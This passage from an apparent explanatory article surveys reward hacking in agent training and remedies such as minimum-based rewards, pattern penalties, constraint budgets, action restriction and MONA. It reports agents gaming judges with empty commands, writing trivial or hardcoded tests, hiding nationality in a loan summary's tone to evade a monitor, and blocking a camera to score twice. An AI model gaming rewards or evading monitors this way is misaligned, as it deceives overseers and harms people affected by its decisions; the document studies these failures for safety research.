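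*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports severe gaming when process rewards were part of training, because a model could reach a very high return by repeating unnecessary steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) found another form of gaming in its training example, where adding up the scores made "thinking" steps more likely and incorrect solution steps less likely. The model learned to write only thinking steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem.

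*Stop Summation* proposes taking the lowest score instead of the sum:

G(t) = min(r(t), r(t+1), …, r(n))

Here r is the score of each step and n is the last step. Standard training algorithms add rewards up, so the method first transforms the scores so that their sum equals the lowest score. The return then stays within the range of a single score, whereas the sum of the original scores grows with the number of steps. In the same training example, the minimum rule lowered the probability of every step and lowered that of the first incorrect step the most.

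The Delta mechanism in the 2024 paper keeps the sum but replaces the scores in it with differences between the scores of adjacent steps. It also drops the reward for the last step. The intermediate scores then cancel, as in the telescoping sum of potential-based shaping.

The next table compares the three rules for a five-step response in which each step scores 0.8. The numbers are invented. The last column uses the simplest difference rule, in which the total is the last score minus the first.

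| Change to the response | Effect on the sum | Effect on the minimum | Effect on the total of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add ten filler steps that score 0.8 | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower the middle step to 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Stop after the first step | −3.2 | 0 | 0 |

Using either the minimum or the differences stops the agent from gaining by adding filler. A single bad step still lowers the minimum, which suits a plan in which every step matters. With the differences, the agent can make up for a bad step in the middle with a good one afterwards, which may suit a plan whose steps matter only for the result they lead to.

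Neither rule encourages the agent to finish, and using the minimum can encourage it to stop early. Suppose each step has a 90% chance of scoring 0.8 and a 10% chance of scoring 0.2. The expected minimum is 0.74 after one step but 0.41 after ten, so an agent that completes a ten-step plan scores 0.33 lower on average than one that stops after the first step. A reward for the final result can make up for this if it is large enough. When there is a plan, a simpler remedy is to score every missing step as zero. The minimum for an unfinished plan is then zero, however well the agent carried out the other steps. This doesn't work for free-form reasoning, which has no specified number of steps.

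The 2024 paper also tests a Clip mechanism, which caps high scores. A cap stops an agent from gaining by repeating steps only if it is zero or lower, since twenty steps capped at 0.5 each can still add up to 10. Clip and Delta both limited the returns that synthetic solutions could reach, and the paper reports that they reduced gaming in training. It also describes applying Clip first and then Delta.

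### A signal that never pays

*Lean4AgenticRL* caps one of its rewards at zero for a similar reason. Its agent fixes software and does other tasks on a command line. It first explores the problem and writes a plan with stages such as reproducing a bug and repairing it. Another language model then translates the plan into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and states what must be true at the end of each stage. A program can test some of these conditions directly, such as whether a certain command has run. A judge model decides the rest, so Lean can guarantee only that the verdicts fit together correctly, not that each one is true.

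Each step the agent takes can receive three signals. The outcome signal is 1 if the agent solves the task and −1 if it doesn't. The stage signal is 1 if the stage meets its conditions and −1 if it doesn't, multiplied by 0.5 in solved tasks and 0.2 in failed ones. The third is the −1 penalty for suspicious patterns described earlier. A flagged step receives at most −1, whatever the other signals are.

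| Outcome | Unflagged step, stage complete | Unflagged step, stage incomplete | Flagged step, stage complete | Flagged step, stage incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Task failed | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 | −1.2 |

With these weights, a failed run cannot score higher than a solved one by completing stages, unless the solved run contains flagged steps. The stage and pattern signals apply only when none of the agent's attempts at a task succeed or at least 75% do. Otherwise, the reward depends only on the outcome. The plan's text is always rewarded only for the outcome, so the agent cannot collect stage rewards directly by writing easier stages. The researchers describe the small weights and the restriction to these groups of attempts as precautions against gaming.

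The evidence for the pattern signal is that a 9-billion-parameter model trained for 30 steps without it soon learned to influence the judge with empty actions. The model printed fixed messages and repeated commands that only read files or did nothing useful. Repeated commands rose 66.8% above the level of the untrained model, whereas training with the signal produced almost none. The model without the signal also made 18.7% more tool calls and solved fewer of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 49.4% compared with 56.0% for the model trained with it. It still did better than the untrained model, which solved 44.0%, so it also learned something useful from the judge's rewards.

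Adding steps can lower this signal's total but never raise it, so an agent cannot accumulate reward by taking extra steps. Rewarding each useful-looking command would encourage the agent to issue as many as possible.

Such a signal can only discourage the behaviors on its list. One rule flags an agent that repeats a command within a stage without changing anything in between, but an agent could avoid it by adding a blank line to a file before each repeat. The rules can also flag honest work. An agent that reruns an unreliable test to see whether it fails every time breaks the rule on repeats, and an agent that pauses while a server starts breaks a rule against commands that only wait. An agent that avoids every flagged pattern may still do the task badly, so the other two signals are still needed.

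The penalty also does little to deter cheating when the agent is failing anyway. In a failed task, a flagged step in an incomplete stage receives −1.2, the same as an unflagged one. If a repeated command convinces the judge that the stage is complete, the flagged step receives −1 instead, and the unflagged steps in the stage rise from −1.2 to −0.8. The agent therefore gets a higher reward by cheating the judge, despite the penalty. This almost never happened in training, perhaps because a flagged step in a solved task can reduce the agent's reward by 2.5 units, which is enough to discourage the habit generally.

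### How reliable the judges are

All these designs depend on how well a program or a model can tell real adherence from a good imitation. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called Plan-RewardBench. It has 1,171 pairs of agent runs. Both runs in a pair have the same task and tools, and a judge has to pick the better one. The worse run is often hard to spot. Some of the worse runs contain natural mistakes, while others are good runs that the researchers altered slightly, for example by making the agent work from a requirement that the user had already changed. Two people who independently compared a sample of pairs agreed well with each other, so the correct choices are reasonably clear.

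The best judge on average, Qwen-Plus, chose correctly 70.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. No judge was best at everything. GPT-5 was the most accurate on whether an agent had refused unsafe requests properly, at 84.8%, but scored 45.8% on the hardest plans, which involved several exchanges with the user. With only 73 pairs in that group, the score could easily have fallen below 50% by chance, but it gives no evidence that GPT-5 could recognise the better run. The judges were mostly models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

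The judges' accuracy fell as runs got longer. It was fairly stable up to about 4,000 tokens, but beyond 32,000 several judges did worse than chance. Accuracy fell most steeply for judges that compare two runs side by side, probably because they had to read both at once. This is a serious limitation for adherence scores, since agents have the most opportunity to leave their plans in long runs.

Other checks give much higher figures. The judge in PilotRL agreed with human experts on 529 of 540 samples, or 98%, although this figure combines adherence with other judgements. In Lean4AgenticRL, another language model reviewed 5,912 stage verdicts and disagreed with 4.8% of them. The most common cause was the judge's limit of about 16,000 tokens at a time, which sometimes left it with incomplete evidence. Both checks used runs from the systems' own tasks, while Wang and colleagues deliberately chose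 pairs that were hard to tell apart. The lower figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a judge errs on ordinary runs, but a better guide to how it handles convincing imitations, which training may produce.

As with missed deviations, a judge's mistakes do more harm when the agent can predict them. Suppose a judge gives 1 to the run it prefers and 0 to the other, and is right 70% of the time. If its mistakes are random, the better run still earns 0.7 on average and the worse one 0.3. But if the mistakes all favour a behaviour the agent can produce at will, even a judge that wrongly approves only 5% of stages gives little protection.

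Many of the mistakes Wang and colleagues describe are predictable in this way. Judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly. They rewarded agents for retrying a failed call without changing anything. When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges favoured the agent that completed the original plan over the one that adapted. Such a judge would penalise an agent for departing from the plan when the designer should want it to. The same errors would affect a system in which the judge approves each step before the agent takes it.

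Wang and colleagues warn that agents could exploit the judges' preference for tool calls by padding their runs with irrelevant ones. They measured the judges' choices but did not test whether an agent trained on those choices would learn to do this. Their prediction is plausible, because the agent in Lean4AgenticRL learned a similar trick, issuing empty commands, within 30 training steps. Simple rules can catch a repeated command or an unchanged retry without a better judge, but they cannot recognise that a plan is out of date, because that requires understanding what the user now wants.

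## Alternatives to putting a price on deviation

An agent will leave the plan if it gains more by deviating than the penalty takes away. To set a large enough penalty, a designer needs to know how much the agent could gain by deviating, and often doesn't. Designs that don't require this knowledge include limiting how much the agent deviates and letting training find the right penalty, removing unplanned actions from the agent's choices, and stopping training from crediting an action with rewards that come later.

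### A budget for deviation

Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, analysed a controller that minimises one cost while keeping others within set limits. Reinforcement learning usually has a reward to maximise instead. For an agent with a plan, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ δ

Here J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its average deviation cost per run, and δ is the budget. The cost might be the number of deviations or the number of metres the agent strays from its route.

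*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) uses this approach to keep the operating costs of dialogue agents, such as excessive compensation, within a budget. It replaces the constrained problem with an unconstrained one:

minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − δ)

The Lagrange multiplier λ acts as a price per unit of cost. Training improves the policy at the current price and also adjusts the price. The basic update is

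new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − δ))

where η is a learning rate. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this combination of a learning rate and a floor at zero as typical.

Suppose each run of the ten-step plan offers one deviation worth 4 units, and the agent can resume the plan afterwards. Suppose also that the checks detect every deviation. The budget is 0.2 deviations per run, η is 2 and λ starts at 3. Three updates might go as follows, using invented figures for the agent's behaviour.

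| Update | Average deviations per run | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.2 | 4.4 |

After the first update, deviating no longer benefits the agent, but its policy changes gradually and it still deviates in half of its runs, so the penalty rises past 4. By the third update, the agent deviates less than the budget allows, so the penalty starts to fall, and deviating will become worthwhile again if it drops below 4. If the agent gained 40 units by deviating, the penalty would keep rising towards 40, whereas a fixed penalty of 5 would be too small to deter it.

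A budget also lets the designer permit occasional deviations, which a fixed penalty cannot reliably do. At a penalty of exactly 4, the agent does equally well whether it deviates or follows the plan, so the penalty doesn't determine how often it deviates. The budget limits it to deviating in a fifth of its runs. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that an optimal policy for such problems may have to choose at random, but that with M constraints, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. With a single budget, the agent might choose randomly between staying and leaving at one point in the plan and never randomise elsewhere.

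The rise and fall of the price in the example is a known weakness. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, report that the basic update, which accumulates past excesses, oscillates and overshoots, so agents break the limit during training. They damped the swings by adding one term for the current excess and another for how fast it is changing. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* also combines the current excess with the accumulated one. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the oscillation further, though only in simulation so far.

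Even so, an adjustable penalty can do better than a fixed one. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), fixed penalty multipliers of 0.1 and 0.2 led to large constraint violations, while a learned multiplier gave the lowest violation rate of the methods compared. Early in training, however, the agent with the learned multiplier met the demand for power by breaking the constraints. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots, gives a similar reason for preferring a budget. With a fixed penalty, training can continue to favour high-reward runs that exceed the acceptable limit.

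Some designers cap the multiplier to protect performance. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested values from 0.3 to 1,000 and set the cap at the highest one before the agent's return fell to 75% or less of what it earned with no penalty. The cap was 1 in one task and 30 in two others, so a workable multiplier can vary widely between tasks. On average, the multiplier peaked at between 25% and 46% of the cap, usually within three episodes, and then declined slowly. But a cap turns the limit back into a penalty that can be outweighed, because an agent will still deviate if it gains more reward than the largest penalty the cap allows for that deviation.

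### Rare deviations within an average limit

The update uses only the average cost, so it doesn't distinguish many small deviations from a few large ones. Suppose a robot may stray from its route by an average of 1 metre per run, and that it gains 0.5 units of reward by straying 1 metre in a run or 80 units by straying 100 metres. Straying 1 metre every run earns an extra 0.5 units per run. Straying 100 metres in one run out of a hundred uses the same budget but earns an average of 0.8 units per run. The robot therefore earns more from the rare large deviation, which may take it into a hospital ward.

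Large deviations that occur at this rate are also hard to correct for. If each update uses 20 runs, about four in five updates will include no deviation and will lower the penalty.

A designer can instead limit how often the agent exceeds its budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) raises the multiplier when the share of runs that exceed the budget is above a tolerated rate, and lowers it when the share is below. If the multiplier settles at a positive value below any cap, the share equals the tolerated rate, so the agent exceeds its budget as often as it is allowed to. This method doesn't limit how far the agent exceeds its budget. With a tolerated rate of 1%, the robot could stray 1,000 metres in one run out of every hundred and still comply.

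McMahan and Zhu, in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter limit: the agent must stay within its budget at every point in every run. This rules out the rare large deviation. As with clawback, the state has to include the running total. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy is computationally intractable in general, but it becomes manageable when deviations can be measured with little numerical precision, as a simple count should allow. The environment can also make the limit impossible to meet. If slips count as deviations and the robot sometimes slips, no policy can guarantee zero deviations.

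All of these limits apply to measured deviation. If the checks catch half of the agent's deviations, a measured average of 0.2 per run means a true average of 0.4.

### Allowing only planned actions

Another option is to prevent the agent from deviating at all. At each step, a program lists the actions the plan allows, sets the probability of every other action to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. Suppose a policy gives the planned move a probability of 60%, a tempting move 30% and a pause 10%, and the plan allows only the planned move and the pause. The agent then makes the planned move 86% of the time and pauses 14% of the time. It never makes the tempting move, however much reward that move would earn. The restriction also works from the first training run, whereas an agent has to incur a penalty before it can learn to avoid it.

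The guarantee covers the agent's choices but not their results. A robot can choose the planned move and slip, and an agent can carry out a permitted step badly. The list must also describe actions precisely enough to exclude the harmful ones. In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out that a computer-using agent prevented from deleting files might still overwrite a file with an empty one, which has the same effect. They consider restricting actions sensible where designers know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to bring about any given outcome. In the real world there are usually many ways, so they don't expect the approach to work for general-purpose AI.

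Restricting an agent's actions does the most harm when the plan fails. An agent that may only move forward and meets a closed door after six steps will push against the door until the episode ends. With a penalty of 3 units for deviating instead, it would have gone around the door and earned the remaining 4 units of reward. Slips cause a similar problem: if each step has a 10% chance of knocking the agent off its route, about 65% of ten-step runs reach a state that isn't on a list covering only the planned states.

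The designer can add actions for such cases, such as moving back towards the nearest planned square or asking for a new plan under one of the amendment rules described earlier. Each addition gives the agent more freedom to do something unintended. A wider version of the same idea is a safe envelope, a region that the agent cannot leave but can act freely within. Farquhar and colleagues mention such an envelope for an agent that manages a data centre. An envelope tolerates obstacles and slips better than a list of planned actions, but it no longer keeps the agent to a particular plan.

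### Approving each step

MONA leaves every action available and changes what training credits it for. Ordinary training credits an action with its immediate reward and with the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits it with

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Training favours the action with the highest sum in each state. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, but must judge the action without seeing its eventual consequences.

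Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several steps into an undesired strategy and earns a high return that no single step would earn alone. Suppose that after six steps of the ten-step plan, the agent can unlock a side door, which earns no immediate reward. Going through the door on the next step earns 8 units, but the agent then cannot return to the plan. The overseer sees no use for the door and expects the agent to resume the plan one step late. The table uses γ = 0.9.

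| Action after six steps | Immediate reward | Value of what follows | Total in ordinary training | Overseer's approval | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the next planned step | 1 | 2.44 | 3.44 | 2.44 | 3.44 |
| Unlock the side door | 0 | 7.20 | 7.20 | 3.10 | 3.10 |

In ordinary training, the 8 units behind the door make unlocking it the better action. Under MONA, those units never count towards the decision to unlock, so the planned step is better. This works even if the overseer doesn't know about the 8 units or recognise the trick. An agent that found the door already unlocked would still learn to go through it, but it would not learn to unlock it.

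Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this point. When a MONA agent acts, it has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence them all. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

It also doesn't protect against tempting actions that give an immediate reward. In the original example, the tempting action gives 4 units immediately and rules out a return to the plan. After six steps, it scores 4 against 3.44 for the planned step, even with an approval of zero. To reverse this, the overseer has to recognise the deviation and subtract more than 0.56 units, which amounts to a deviation penalty.

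### Experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the two that used language models, both methods gave the same rewards at each step, so the only difference was whether training passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and for the share of those tests its code passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. It earned more measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they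 acknowledge that this may have affected how it learned.

The second environment tested whether a model would evade a monitor. The model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A second model penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

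Each method had five training runs. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, while the ordinary agent scored well above that and incurred almost no penalties from the monitor. In one example, the ordinary agent described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the tone then guided its decision. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply reduced the ordinary agent's performance but not the MONA agent's. The ordinary agent's behaviour fits the first part of Byrnes's argument, that penalising visible misconduct can teach an agent to hide it.

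The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 unit of reward, so an agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. MONA agents with accurate approval pushed in one box, while agents that optimised over enough future steps blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents had to look further ahead to do the task well. In some of these cases, agents that looked ahead by a certain range of steps still did the task well without blocking the camera.

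The MONA paper also reports a repeat of the test with neural networks. In two of three ordinary runs, the agent learned to block the camera, while with MONA it learned the intended behaviour. When MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the blocking, so the method does more than steer exploration away from it.

These results are good evidence that cutting off later rewards removes the incentive in tasks where researchers know the trick. However, the language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers chose all three environments because ordinary training would go wrong in them. The results therefore provide little evidence about how much performance MONA would lose on ordinary tasks.

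### What the overseer can foresee

An agent trained with MONA depends on the overseer to recognise which actions will be useful later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy for the task's reward if the overseer's approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy. If the approval equals the next state's value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Neither result helps with a strategy whose value no overseer can recognise. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

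When an agent is following a plan, it can be useful for approval to depend on what the overseer knows. If the plan goes through a door that turns out to be closed, an overseer who sees this can approve of going around it, which a list of permitted actions would forbid. But an overseer who relies on the planner's map may keep approving attempts to walk through the door.

Basing approval on what happens after each action can restore the original problem. If an overseer approves a step because the plan went well afterwards, the approval passes later reward back to that step. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model picked it up.

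Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested approval from simple trained models instead of a perfect overseer. These models estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour and to the camera trick, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The table compares the best run with neural-network results that the original researchers released. Heath analysed those results but did not repeat the training at full scale.

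| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent usually failed at the task, and as Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The best run lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent agent, or it might bring back the trick.

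### Gaming within a step, and tasks that are hard to divide

MONA does not prevent gaming within a single step. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that their coding agent sometimes wrote a function with a separate case for each test, returning the expected answer without solving the problem. This was not worthwhile in the end because the reward included a penalty of 0.002 units per character of code, so 500 characters cancelled out the full reward for passing every test. A shorter trick would have escaped that penalty. Farquhar and colleagues argue that gaming within one step is usually easier to detect and less dangerous than gaming over many, provided the steps are small enough.

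Choosing a step size is difficult for many tasks. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, and keeping it well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm. Some tasks may have no such step. When a coding agent opens a file, its overseer may be unable to tell whether this will help until the agent has read it. If the step is instead "find and fix the bug", the overseer has a result to judge, but the agent can write a trivial test and pass it within the same step.

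A commenter on the blog post asked how MONA would work for an agent that uses a computer, and whether such an agent would just learn actions that look good to the judges. Shah replied that an overseer's occasional mistakes need not ruin the task. If the overseer approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, the overseer can approve going back at the next step. He suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, and grouping perhaps a hundred clicks and keystrokes into one step. His answer is reasonable for tasks with visible, reversible progress, but less convincing for research or negotiation, where a poor early step may look sensible for weeks.

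A designer can also count rewards over the next few steps during training, so that the overseer needs less foresight. In Camera Dropbox, this tended to improve performance but made the camera trick more likely. The number of steps that can safely be counted depends on the length of the shortest trick, which the designer usually doesn't know. In the side-door example, counting the reward from one further step would bring back the incentive to unlock the door.
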